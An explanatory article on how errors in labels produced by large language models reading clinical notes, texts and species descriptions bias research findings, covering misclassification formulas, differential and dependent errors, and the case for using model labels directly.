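# How model errors enter scientific datasets and change research findings

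## How model output becomes research data

Many of the facts that researchers want to analyse exist only as prose, in doctors' notes, news reports, party manifestos or printed descriptions of plants. Statistical software needs a table, with a row for each patient or article and a column for each fact. For a long time people converted the text by hand, or wrote keyword rules that worked for narrow cases. Since about 2022 researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a document and an instruction, and its answers go into the table, including some that are wrong.

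*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from drug safety. A researcher wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse events, such as rashes, than a standard one. The rashes appear only in the free text of the hospital notes, and having a specialist read the notes of 10,000 patients is slow and expensive. Instead, an LLM reads them and writes a 1 for each patient whose notes mention an adverse event and a 0 for everyone else. The researcher then uses this column of 1s and 0s to compare the two drugs.

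Yang and Wang simulated this study, so they could set the true event rates in advance. About half of the patients on the new drug have an adverse event, against about 30% on the standard drug. With 5,000 patients on each, that is roughly 2,500 events and 1,500. One of their simulated annotators labels 93.6% of the records correctly. Its mistakes are all missed events, and it misses 25% of the events on the new drug but only 1% of those on the standard drug. The column therefore contains about 1,875 events for the new drug and still about 1,500 for the standard one. This shrinks the gap between the drugs from about 20 percentage points to less than 8 and makes the new drug look much safer than it is.

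### The basic terms

The column of ones and zeros is an *extracted variable*, a column of research data that a model filled in by reading text, images or records. To check its accuracy, the researcher compares it with reference labels. A *reference label* is the value that a trusted procedure gives for a record. That procedure is usually careful reading by an expert, here a safety specialist reading the same notes. The records that have both a model label and a reference label make up the *validation sample*. It tends to be small because expert review of patient charts is expensive, as *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) points out.

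*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative. The simulated annotator has a sensitivity of 75% for patients on the new drug and 99% for the rest, with a specificity of 100% for both groups. Accuracy combines the two measures, weighted by how common the event is. If 2% of patients get a rash, a model that labels every patient negative is 98% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* (Ge, Sun and Wang, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, including one in which ChatGPT-4 judged which of 597 emergency patients had epilepsy. The model's specificity was 81.4% and its sensitivity 17.6%, so it missed more than four in five of the patients who had epilepsy.

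Researchers usually compare the drugs with a regression, a formula fitted to the table that predicts one column from the others. A *regression coefficient* is the change in the predicted outcome when one of those other columns goes up by one and the rest stay fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome, this change is normally measured in the logarithm of the odds. The true coefficient for the new antibiotic is 1.0, so the drug multiplies the odds of an adverse event by about 2.7. Yang and Wang got 0.37 from the annotator's column, which would mean the drug multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

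Researchers report a coefficient with a *confidence interval*, a range computed so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The interval accounts for random variation in which patients were sampled, but not for wrong labels unless the analyst includes label error in the calculation.

Where the mistakes fall matters most for the comparison. *Non-differential error* occurs at the same rates whatever the values of the other variables in the analysis. *Differential error* occurs at rates that vary with another variable, such as the drug a patient received. Yang and Wang also simulated an annotator that flips 15% of all labels at random for both drugs. It is only 85% accurate, but its coefficient of 0.62 is closer to the truth than the 0.37 from the annotator that is 93.6% accurate. The section "How misclassified data bias an estimate" gives the formulas.

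### From the notes to the table

Researchers have to decide what counts as an adverse event before any model runs, and this can be difficult. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied 293 patients who had received CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that re-engineers a patient's own immune cells. The therapy can cause cytokine release syndrome (CRS), a dangerous immune overreaction. Clinicians who watch for it often write "CRS grade 0" in the daily note to mean that the patient does not have it. Counting every mention of the syndrome would therefore include those patients as cases. The team told the model to record grade 0 where it appeared, then treated it as absence. Mistakes at this stage are easy to see because the definition is only a few sentences long, and any colleague can read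 and dispute it.

Researchers then turn the definition into a prompt, the written instruction to the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to write a codebook first, with rules and examples for each category, and to build the prompt from it. It also recommends keeping an expert-labelled subset out of the prompt's examples, because a model tested on cases it has already seen will look more accurate than it is. If the study will compare groups, the subset should contain enough records from each, so the antibiotic study would need enough patients on each drug.

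The next step is labelling, which involves choices that rarely get much attention. Guillot and colleagues started with 25,974 notes, dropped the very short and very long ones, and kept only doctors' progress notes, which left 4,762. An event that only a nurse wrote down could not enter the data. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 read each remaining note, and two clinicians checked its answers on 50 of them. Accuracy was 0.97 for the grade of cytokine release syndrome and 0.62 for naming which of 25 listed adverse events a note described. Newer models would very likely do better. At this stage, though, anyone who looks can see even a weak model's errors, because the note and the answer can be compared directly.

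A model's errors stop being visible when the researcher stores its answers. A patient's note stays in the hospital's system while a 1 or a 0 goes into the table, so people who work with the table can't check the label against the note. Some teams do record the source of each label. In *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes refines glucagon-like peptide-1 initiation*, Varma, Murugadoss and colleagues (2026) used a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to read the notes of patients with prescriptions for semaglutide or tirzepatide, two drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Their system linked every answer to the sentence behind it. But the links work only inside the company platform that holds the records, and the underlying data cannot leave it.

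The narrow confidence interval in Varma and colleagues' comparison of two drugs does not account for the model's errors. Among 553,073 patients, the notes confirmed an early start on the drug for 37.5% of those prescribed semaglutide and 35.2% of those prescribed tirzepatide, a difference of 2.31 percentage points (interval 2.03 to 2.58). When physicians checked 221 of the model's judgements on whether a patient was taking the drug, 88.2% were right. (The figures are not directly comparable, since fixed rules combine several judgements into one verdict per patient, and the team deliberately over-sampled rare types of note for the check.) The article's main text gives one accuracy for both drugs together. If the final verdicts caught 85% of true starts on semaglutide and 80% of those on tirzepatide, with no false positives, that alone would produce the whole gap between two drugs that patients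 start equally often. Nobody outside the team can tell whether anything like this happened. Varma and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and warn of other differences between the two groups of patients.

Readers of a published paper usually see only the coefficient, the interval and perhaps an overall accuracy. If the table goes online, other researchers can use the column of model output for purposes nobody has checked it for. "How errors travel when datasets and papers are reused" covers the effects of this reuse.

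### Why the errors stay silent

When a model misreads a note, it enters a 0 in a column that is mostly zeros, so the error doesn't stand out. Errors in richer data can also look like ordinary values. *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions* (Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn 1,121 published descriptions of Australian daisies into a table of 51 traits. A comparison of 109 of the descriptions with the table found an error rate of 5.8%. Most of the errors were real information about the wrong part of the plant, such as the size of a whole flower head entered as the size of its bracts. A plausible length from a neighbouring organ will pass most automatic checks, whereas a length in centimetres in a column of millimetres may stand out as an outlier.

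The table also omits the model's uncertainty. An LLM computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities differ between close calls and easy ones, but the researcher normally keeps only the chosen answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) criticises treating such output as deterministic data. When Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr ran their 109 descriptions through GPT-4o a second time, 16.7% of the cells that had a value in at least one run had a value in only one. A user who downloads a table from a single run cannot tell which filled cells might have been empty in another run, or which empty cells might have been filled.

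The accuracy figure that accompanies a dataset is an average. The error rate for daisies is 5.8% overall but 2.1% for traits of the fruit and its bristles, so it must be higher than 5.8% for some other organs. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* reports over 90% accuracy overall in a set of trials on Philippine vertebrates, but very low accuracy for some taxa. Someone who studies one of those taxa would learn little from the overall figure. In the antibiotic study, the headline figure is 93.6%, but the researcher needs the sensitivity for each drug.

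### How widespread the practice is

Medical researchers use LLMs to extract data from clinical notes because much of what happens to patients never reaches a structured field. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, counts 26 studies that applied LLMs to clinical notes and similar records to find harm from drugs. Structured fields can also be misleading. Varma and colleagues found that tirzepatide patients stayed on treatment longer than semaglutide patients according to prescription records, but the difference almost disappeared in the notes. They argue that a prescription records what a doctor intended, which may not be what the patient took. In a study of 69 epilepsy operations from the review by Ge and colleagues, a Mistral model sorted good outcomes from bad with 91.2% accuracy, and the resulting estimate of cost-effectiveness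 differed by about 2% from the one based on a hand-kept database. That result is encouraging, but 69 cases is a very small sample.

Social scientists use LLMs mostly to sort texts into categories. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) draws on 2,143 papers that leading journals published between 2022 and late 2025, and identifies 27 in which an LLM produced quantitative measurements, for 50 tasks in total. The 27 papers are not a sample of such work, so their share of the 2,143 is not a rate of use. The measurements were most commonly inputs to the paper's primary analysis.

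Biology has gone furthest in building extraction into shared infrastructure. MorphoBank is a public repository of tables that score the anatomical features of living and fossil species, which biologists use to work out evolutionary trees. It had received 595 files that included the scores but not the descriptions that explain them, so readers could not tell what a 0 or a 1 stood for. Its staff built a tool, MatrixCurator, that finds the descriptions in the original publications. *How an intern used LLMs to recover missing information* (Morton, 2026) reports that they have used it on more than 400 papers and 35,000 entries. The best version, which runs on Google's Gemini, averaged 91.82% accuracy before human review. If that rate held for all 35,000 entries, about 2,900 would have been wrong before review. The worst errors for later users were plausible descriptions with no support in the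 publication.

At MorphoBank, a curator checks every entry against the source document before it enters the database, which is the last point at which the two are easy to compare. MorphoBank has released a trial version that outside researchers can run on their own papers, and it encourages them to do the same checking, but it is unclear whether they will. Other repositories are moving in the same direction. *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation* (Macneil, 2026) summarises a Research Data Alliance meeting in October 2026 at which curators from several fields described AI tools already in use or in testing, and agreed that human oversight was still essential. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (Balhoff and Lapp, 2026) is more optimistic about newer models, at least for matching descriptions of organisms to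 standard terms.

As LLM labelling spread, much of the advice to researchers neglected validation. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in March 2025 and selected 93 papers that tested LLMs on social-science labelling or gave guidance on it. Of these, 85 recommended using LLMs, at least under some conditions, and 8 advised against it. The reviewers judged that 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. Since 77 of the 93 papers measured a model's performance on some dataset, the criticism is presumably that papers reported good results on their own texts and then recommended the model without telling readers to check it on theirs.

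The reviewers counted only four papers out of 93 that mentioned that wrong labels could lead to false conclusions in later statistical analysis, though they cite five references for this, so the true number may be five. The review left out papers with fewer than three citations a year, and it covers papers about the method, so it measures what researchers were being told rather than what they did. Most of the papers tested GPT models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. A better model would not have changed the omission that Baumann and colleagues complain of, because reporting only that a model is 95% accurate does not tell readers which 5% of its labels are wrong.

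## How misclassified data bias an estimate

Statisticians worked out how wrong labels affect an estimate long before language models existed, mostly for medical tests and surveys. Their formulas depend only on the error rates, so they apply to an LLM reading hospital notes as well as to a blood test. The simplest case is estimating a single percentage.

### The true rate and the recorded rate

Suppose a share $p$ of patients had an adverse event, and a model with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ reads their notes. It catches a fraction $Se$ of the events and wrongly flags a fraction $1 - Sp$ of the other patients, so the share it records as positive is

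$$p^* = Se\,p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

Suppose a model records whether patients had an event, with a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.98. If 20% of patients had the event, the model will correctly record it for 17.5% of patients and falsely record it for 1.6%. The total, 19.1%, is close to the true rate. If only 2% had the event, the model will correctly record it for 1.75% and falsely record it for 1.96%. The recorded rate is then nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the recorded events never happened. This is because false positives come from patients without the event, and when an event is rare, that is almost everyone. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) notes that errors of specificity usually bias a prevalence estimate more than errors of sensitivity.

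Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{p^* + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, equals 1 for perfect labels and 0 when the model flags patients at the same rate whether or not they had the event. When it is 0, the labels carry no information about $p$, so no formula can recover $p$ from them.

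The correction depends on how accurately the researcher knows the error rates. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues applied it to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the validation study estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

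Assumed error rates that don't fit the data can also produce impossible estimates. If a model records events in 1% of patients and the researcher assumes a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is negative, because false positives alone should have come to about 2%. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a result at least rules out some assumptions about the error rates.

### Equal error rates shrink a difference

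Most studies compare groups. If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the false-positive terms partly cancel when the researcher subtracts one recorded rate from the other, and what remains is

$$p_1^* - p_0^* = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0).$$

With the error rates above, the multiplier is 0.855. True risks of 30% and 20% are recorded as 27.65% and 19.1%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.55. This shrinkage towards zero is called *attenuation*. The higher-risk group still looks higher, provided the multiplier is positive. Groups with equal true risks have equal expected recorded risks, so the errors don't generate false findings. They do make real differences harder to detect, and the researcher would need about 31% more records to have the same chance of finding this one.

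If a model misses the same fraction of events in two groups and produces no false positives, the ratio of the two risks doesn't change. False positives move the ratio towards 1, especially when events are rare. With a specificity of 0.98, for example, true risks of 2% and 1% appear as 3.7% and 2.9%, so a doubling of risk looks like an increase of about 30%.

The model may also get the grouping variable wrong. In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson worked out what happens when a study misclassifies both the disease and a risk factor such as smoking. If half the sample smokes and all four error rates are 10%, the measured difference in disease rates between smokers and non-smokers is 0.64 of the true difference. Under their formula, the difference shrinks more when the risk factor is rare. If 10% of people smoke, error rates of 10% in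 the smoking variable alone leave 0.49 of the true difference, because half of the recorded smokers are non-smokers.

### Unequal error rates create a difference

Suppose two groups of patients, A and B, have the same true risk, but the model misses more events in group B, perhaps because that group's doctors write shorter notes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
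| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Recorded risk | 20.6% | 17.6% |

Most people would be happy with either accuracy figure, yet the table now shows a three-point gap between groups that don't differ. With 500 records per group, the gap is about 1.2 times its standard error (z = 1.2), and a careful researcher would put it down to chance. With 10,000 per group, z is about 5.4. If the labels were right and the groups equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million samples. The extra data makes the false finding look nearly certain because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. This is a particular problem for LLM labelling, whose main attraction is that researchers can afford to label everything.

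When two groups share a true risk $p$, the false gap between them is

$$p\,(Se_A - Se_B) + (1 - p)(Sp_B - Sp_A).$$

Only the first part contributes here, and it equals 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. The second part has more weight whenever fewer than half of the patients have the event. At a risk of 20%, a one-point difference in specificity biases the estimate four times as much as a one-point difference in sensitivity. Goldberg reached a similar conclusion in *The Effects of Misclassification* (1975), using realistic error rates for medical screening. False-positive rates, and especially the difference in those rates between the groups, caused most of the bias.

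Unequal errors can also hide a real gap. If group B's true risk were 23.8%, the recorded risks in A and B would be identical. In other cases, unequal errors exaggerate a gap. Yang and Wang simulated another annotator with almost the same accuracy (93.8%) as the one that made the new antibiotic look too safe. This one missed 3% of the events on the new drug and 30% of those on the standard drug, which produced a coefficient of 1.43 when the true value was 1.0.

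A researcher who notices the errors may still correct them in the wrong way. Suppose the validation sample gives one overall sensitivity for the two groups, 0.875, and the researcher puts it into the Rogan-Gladen formula for both. The corrected risks are 21.8% and 18.2%, so the false gap grows from 3 points to 3.5. The formula has undone an attenuation that never took place. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for each group unless there is reason to think they are equal. With separate rates, both corrected risks come out at exactly 20%. ("When errors differ between groups" covers how far real models differ in this way.)

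### What happens in a regression

Economists, who usually work with regressions, reached the same results by a different method. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, apply these results to LLM labels and trace them to Bound, Brown, Duncan and Rodgers's 1994 study of labour-market surveys. The method is to define each record's error as the model's label minus the true value, and then check what the error is correlated with.

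When the model's label is the outcome, the estimated coefficient equals the true coefficient plus the coefficient from regressing the error on the same covariates. In the running example, the average error is +0.6 points in group A and −2.4 points in group B. The false gap between the groups is the difference between these averages, three points.

Errors that average to zero across a sample can still bias an estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about using LLMs in place of survey participants, gives a simple example in which a model scores one of two equal groups too high by $\delta/2$ on average and the other too low by $\delta/2$. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by $\delta$. This is the shift in the slope, which equals the covariance of group and error, $\delta/4$, divided by the variance of the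 group variable, $1/4$.

Errors in a yes-or-no label depend on its true value, because a true 1 can only be mislabelled as 0 and a true 0 only as 1. The rule often taught in textbooks, that random noise in an outcome widens the confidence interval without changing the slope, holds for a continuous measure whose noise is unrelated to its true value. With yes-or-no labels, the group with more events has more downward errors. In the comparison of 30% with 20%, the average errors are −2.35 and −0.9 points, and the difference of −1.45 points reduces the gap from 10 points to 8.55.

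Matters get more complicated when the model's label is a covariate, one of the columns that explain the outcome. The classic result is for a continuous variable with independent random noise. Its coefficient shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_U^2},$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_U^2$ that of the noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the truth, 80% of the coefficient remains. For a yes-or-no covariate on its own, the factor is the share of recorded positives that are right, plus the share of recorded negatives that are right, minus 1.

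This factor can be small even when accuracy is high. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, describe a study of 10,335 mothers and their children in which a research nurse checked the charts of 996 pairs. The hospital database was wrong about the child's asthma in 10.4% of the checked records. Of the recorded negatives, 97% were right, but of the recorded cases only 57% were. If those rates held throughout, a researcher who used the asthma column to predict something else would get a coefficient about 0.54 of its true size, from data that are almost 90% accurate. (The errors came from conventional hospital data, but the arithmetic would be the same for an LLM.)

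The second term in Ludwig and colleagues' formula for a covariate reflects any link between the model's label and the part of the outcome that the true covariate does not explain. For instance, an LLM might be more likely to code an infection as severe when the same note mentions a rash. Recorded severity would then predict rashes better than true severity does, and the coefficient could be too large.

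### Errors in a control variable

A mislabelled confounder can do more damage than errors in the treatment or outcome, the two variables researchers tend to worry about. A *confounder* is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome, so the analysis has to adjust for it. Suppose the new antibiotic has no effect on rashes and half of the patients have a severe infection. Doctors give the new drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and rashes appear in 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, whichever drug they take. The raw rash rates are 34% on the new drug and 16% on the old one. Severity explains the whole 18-point gap, so comparing patients of equal severity would remove it.

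If an LLM reads severity from the notes with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for both drugs and whether or not the patient had a rash, comparing patients with the same recorded severity still leaves a gap of 8.4 points. The 90% accurate labels remove just over half of the confounding. Some remains because 97% of the patients recorded as severe on the new drug really are severe cases, compared with only 69% on the old drug. The analysis therefore finds a substantial false effect for a harmless drug, even though the errors are non-differential.

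Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, gives a general version for any number of covariates. The owner of a validation sample regresses each true covariate on all the extracted ones and collects the slopes in a matrix, $\mathbf{B}$. The coefficients that a later user gets are then approximately $\mathbf{B}^\top \boldsymbol{\beta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds the true ones. The diagonal entries scale each variable's own effect, and the off-diagonal entries carry part of one variable's effect into another's coefficient. In the antibiotic example, the drug still predicts true severity with a slope of 0.28 after adjustment for recorded severity. Multiplying by severity's 30-point effect on rashes gives the leftover 8.4 points. (The result is exact for a linear regression with non-differential errors and approximate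 for the survival models that Sondhi studies.)

Sondhi also observes that two extraction systems can have identical accuracy scores for every variable and still have different matrices, so those scores aren't enough to tell how wrong a regression will be. Similarly, Ludwig and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of estimates, a guarantee that no label is off by more than a small amount limits the bias, but only perfect labels rule out bias in every possible analysis.

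### Does error only weaken findings?

Researchers who know that their labels are noisy often offer the reassurance that noise pushes estimates towards zero, so the true effect is, if anything, larger than the reported one. In 1954 Bross asked how misclassification would affect the conclusions people draw from the usual significance tests on a two-by-two table. By 1968 Gullen and colleagues had shown that, under their assumptions, the apparent difference between two groups is never larger than the real one, and they found "some comfort" in that. They left out two cases that turned out to matter: classifications with more than two categories, where they guessed that the comforting features would carry over, and errors in one variable that depend on errors in the other, which they thought might belong under selection bias instead.

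Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, trace misuse of the rule to at least 1958, when it appeared in a paper on circumcision and cervical cancer. The rule is still used. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ*, from December 2025, argues that because error in measuring fluoride is non-differential, the true association may be stronger than the observed one. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* also includes the rule but adds "with some exceptions".

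The exceptions to the rule are so broad that it is a poor default for LLM labels. According to Jurek and colleagues, it requires error rates that are exactly equal across groups, a variable with only two categories, and errors that are independent of errors in other variables. It also assumes that the misclassification doesn't interact with other biases such as confounding.

When a variable has more than two categories, non-differential error can exaggerate some differences and shrink others. Suppose an LLM sorts patients into no dose, low dose and high dose of a drug, with true risks of 10%, 12% and 30%. It correctly classifies everyone who took nothing, but swaps low and high for 20% of the rest, whatever their outcome. If the two dose groups are equally large, the recorded risk in the low-dose group is 15.6%, so the excess risk from a low dose appears to be 5.6 points instead of 2. The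 high dose looks somewhat safer than it is, and the gap between low and high shrinks. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes this pattern, and *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* uses a related point against a study whose authors had argued that, in most scenarios, their exposure errors could only have weakened the result. Social scientists who code texts as positive, neutral or negative have the same problem.

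Merging categories is a risky fix. Jurek and colleagues warn that cutting a continuous or many-level score into fewer groups can turn non-differential error into differential error. Suppose an LLM rates each speech's hostility from 0 to 100, with random noise, and the researcher labels everything above 50 hostile. If more hostile speeches are more likely to have the outcome, then among speeches that truly belong below 50, those with the outcome will tend to have true scores closer to 50. The same noise will therefore mislabel a larger share of them as hostile than of those without it.

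**Almost equal error rates.** *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008), a follow-up by Jurek and others, gives examples in which error rates that are only approximately equal bias an estimate away from zero. Suppose the true risks are 5% on a new drug and 4% on an old one, and the model's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If specificity is 0.99 for both, the measured gap is 0.89 points instead of one, as the rule predicts. If specificity is 0.98 for the new drug, the measured gap is 1.84 points. A validation sample would rarely reveal this difference in specificity, because experts would need to check about 2,300 true negatives per drug to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Jurek and others advise against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts of the study.

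**Grouped data.** Researchers often label individual texts and then analyse averages, such as the share of negative articles in each newspaper. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains why misclassification then makes the slope steeper instead of flatter. Misclassification shrinks the differences between newspapers' recorded shares, multiplying them by $Se + Sp - 1$, but doesn't change the newspapers' outcomes, such as sales. The same difference in sales therefore goes with a smaller difference in recorded share, which makes the slope steeper. With the multiplier of 0.855, it is about 17% too steep.

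Even when all its conditions hold, the rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study, not the result of each one. Jurek and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised their risk from 1% to 1.5%, and misclassified exposure with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The average risk ratio was 1.28 instead of 1.5. But 19% of the simulated studies overestimated the true ratio, and 9% gave a ratio below 1, which would suggest that the exposure was protective.

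Part of this is ordinary sampling variation, which would exist even with perfect labels. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don’t Always Go as Expected*, isolated the effect of the label errors by comparing each simulated study with the same study without errors. When the measurement missed 5% of exposed people and made no other mistakes, the errors made the estimate larger in 46% of the studies, though usually only slightly. In those studies, the measurement had by chance missed a larger share of the exposed people who stayed healthy than of those who became ill. When the measurement instead identified every exposed person but labelled 20% of unexposed people as exposed (a specificity of 0.80), the errors made the estimate larger in only 0.4% of the studies.

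Chance matters less in the large datasets that LLMs make possible. When Jurek and colleagues raised the baseline risk from 1% to 10%, which gave them ten times as many cases, nearly every estimate fell between 1 and the true value. The other exceptions are a greater concern in a study with tens of thousands of labelled records, because a larger sample does not reduce them.

### When one model fills in both columns

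Errors in two variables are *dependent* when an error in one makes an error in the other more or less likely, even among records with the same true values. A model that extracts the exposure and the outcome from the same document will probably make dependent errors, which can create an association in the data even when the exposure and outcome are unrelated.

Suppose a model extracts painkiller use and rashes from the notes of 10,000 patients. Half of them take the painkiller, and a fifth get a rash whether they take it or not. In a fifth of the notes, which are very long, the model misses the relevant page and records neither a painkiller nor a rash. It reads the rest perfectly. It then records 4,000 painkiller users, of whom 800 (20%) have a rash. The other 6,000 patients, who include the 2,000 with misread notes, also have 800 recorded rashes (13.3%). The painkiller therefore appears to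 raise the risk of a rash by half.

An ordinary validation report would not reveal a problem. The model's sensitivity for rashes is 80% among both painkiller users and non-users, and its sensitivity for painkiller use is 80% with or without a rash, so both errors are non-differential. If the model had missed as many rashes and painkillers as it did, but independently of each other, the recorded risk of a rash would have been 16% in both groups.

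Epidemiologists know this problem from questionnaires. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists it among the exceptions to the rule, for studies in which participants report both their exposure and their illness on the same form. Jurek and colleagues give the example of a diet history used to calculate several nutrients, where a forgotten meal affects them all. Shaw and Shepherd describe how one wrong diagnosis date in hospital data sets off "a cascade of correlated errors", because the measures of the patient's health at diagnosis come from the wrong time and the time from diagnosis to the outcome is also wrong.

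LLM extraction has close equivalents to all of these. A model that mistakes a paragraph about a patient's mother for one about the patient can get both the drug and the disease wrong. A sparse note gives it little information about either. The model may also use one answer as a clue to the other. If it has learned that penicillin often causes rashes, it might read an ambiguous "skin changes" as a rash more often when the note mentions penicillin, which makes the error in the outcome differential as well.

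Using separate prompts, or a second model for the second column, should help with the last of these, but it won't supply information missing from a sparse note. Walter and Irwig expected human observers' errors to be correlated for similar reasons, since some patients are borderline for everyone and clinicians with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues expect the labels of different LLMs to be correlated too, because their training data overlap.

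Errors in the exposure and the outcome can together reverse a conclusion. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, started from data on 33,007 people who had survived a heart attack. Those who took statins had lower odds of another attack within a year, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.573. The team then added simulated dependent and differential errors to both variables, and the odds ratio rose to 1.120, which made statins look slightly harmful. Correcting the outcome alone lowered it only to 0.934. Correcting both variables together restored 0.573, but this required records with both the true exposure and the true outcome. If experts check the exposure in one set of records and the outcome in another, they can estimate the error rate for each variable but can't tell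 whether the errors fall on the same patients.

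## The case for using model labels directly

The formulas above apply to human coders as much as to models. People misread notes, get tired and gradually change how they apply a rule, and researchers have long used human-coded data in regressions without correcting for these errors. If a model makes no more mistakes than the coders it replaces, supporters of direct use see no reason to hold its labels to a stricter standard. Most of the papers that Baumann and colleagues reviewed recommended LLM labelling under at least some conditions.

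Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, make the case for social science. They argue that researchers can use model labels in ordinary statistical analyses, with the same care as any other measurement, if the labels are accurate and direct. A label is accurate if it agrees with an accepted benchmark, usually human coding. It is direct if the model got it from the text, and not from memory or a correlated clue, such as guessing a politician's view on the environment from their party. Their software, GABRIEL, puts the same question about every document to OpenAI's GPT models and collects the answers in a spreadsheet. (Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski did this work while there.)

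Much of the appeal of model labels is their low cost. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 100,000 church sermons on ten attributes would cost about $1,083 with GPT-5 and about $700,000 with people paid $15 an hour. Most researchers would not attempt the study at the second price. Flatiron Health, which sells research data drawn from cancer patients' records, similarly argues that recording cancer progression (when a patient's disease gets worse) by hand took too much labour to do at scale.

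Cheap labels also weaken the objection that models are noisy, because researchers can label more records. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85 in two groups whose true risks are 30% and 20%. The recorded risks would be 36% and 29%, and a researcher would need about 2.4 times as many records to have the same chance of detecting the difference as with error-free labels. At the sermon prices, a model label costs about 1/650 as much as a human one, so the extra labels are easy to afford. The estimated difference would still be too small, but supporters can reply that a difference detected despite the noise is probably real. That reply depends on the error rates being equal in both groups.

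### Judging a model against people

A model that disagrees with a human coder may be right. Suppose coders label 90% of yes-or-no records correctly and make their mistakes independently. A perfect model would score only 90% against one coder's labels. A second coder would score 82%, because the two coders would both be right on 81% of records and both wrong on 1%. A model that scores 82% may therefore be as accurate as the coders it replaces.

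Asirvatham and colleagues compared GPT-5 with individual human raters. They correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters, then checked whether GPT-5's scores matched the human average as closely. Of the 23 variables, GPT-5 did better than the human raters on 13 and worse on 3, and there was no detectable difference on the other 7.

This is weaker evidence about reading than it seems, because GPT-5 read no document for 21 of the 23 variables. Those 21 come from Varieties of Democracy, a database in which experts score countries' institutions year by year. GPT-5 received a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and rated features such as press freedom from what it had learned in training, which may have included the database's published scores. Asirvatham and colleagues think memorised scores are unlikely to explain the result, because the much smaller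 GPT-5-mini did similarly well and has less room to store them. On the two variables that did involve reading, GPT-5 judged politeness better than the human raters but formality worse.

A fair comparison also gives people and models the same instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) does this for texts from 13 political science articles, with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It measures agreement among the human coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha corrects for chance because two careless coders who mark nearly everything "no" will agree most of the time.

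Another approach is to send disagreements back to an expert. The health-data company Tempus did this in *An agentic AI workflow for automated high fidelity curation of cancer diagnosis*, and some of the original manual labels turned out to be wrong. The model's F1 score rose from 0.91 to 0.96 for histology (the type of tumour under the microscope) and from 0.83 to above 0.91 for the stage of the cancer. The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of recorded positives that are right, with *recall*, another name for sensitivity:

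$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

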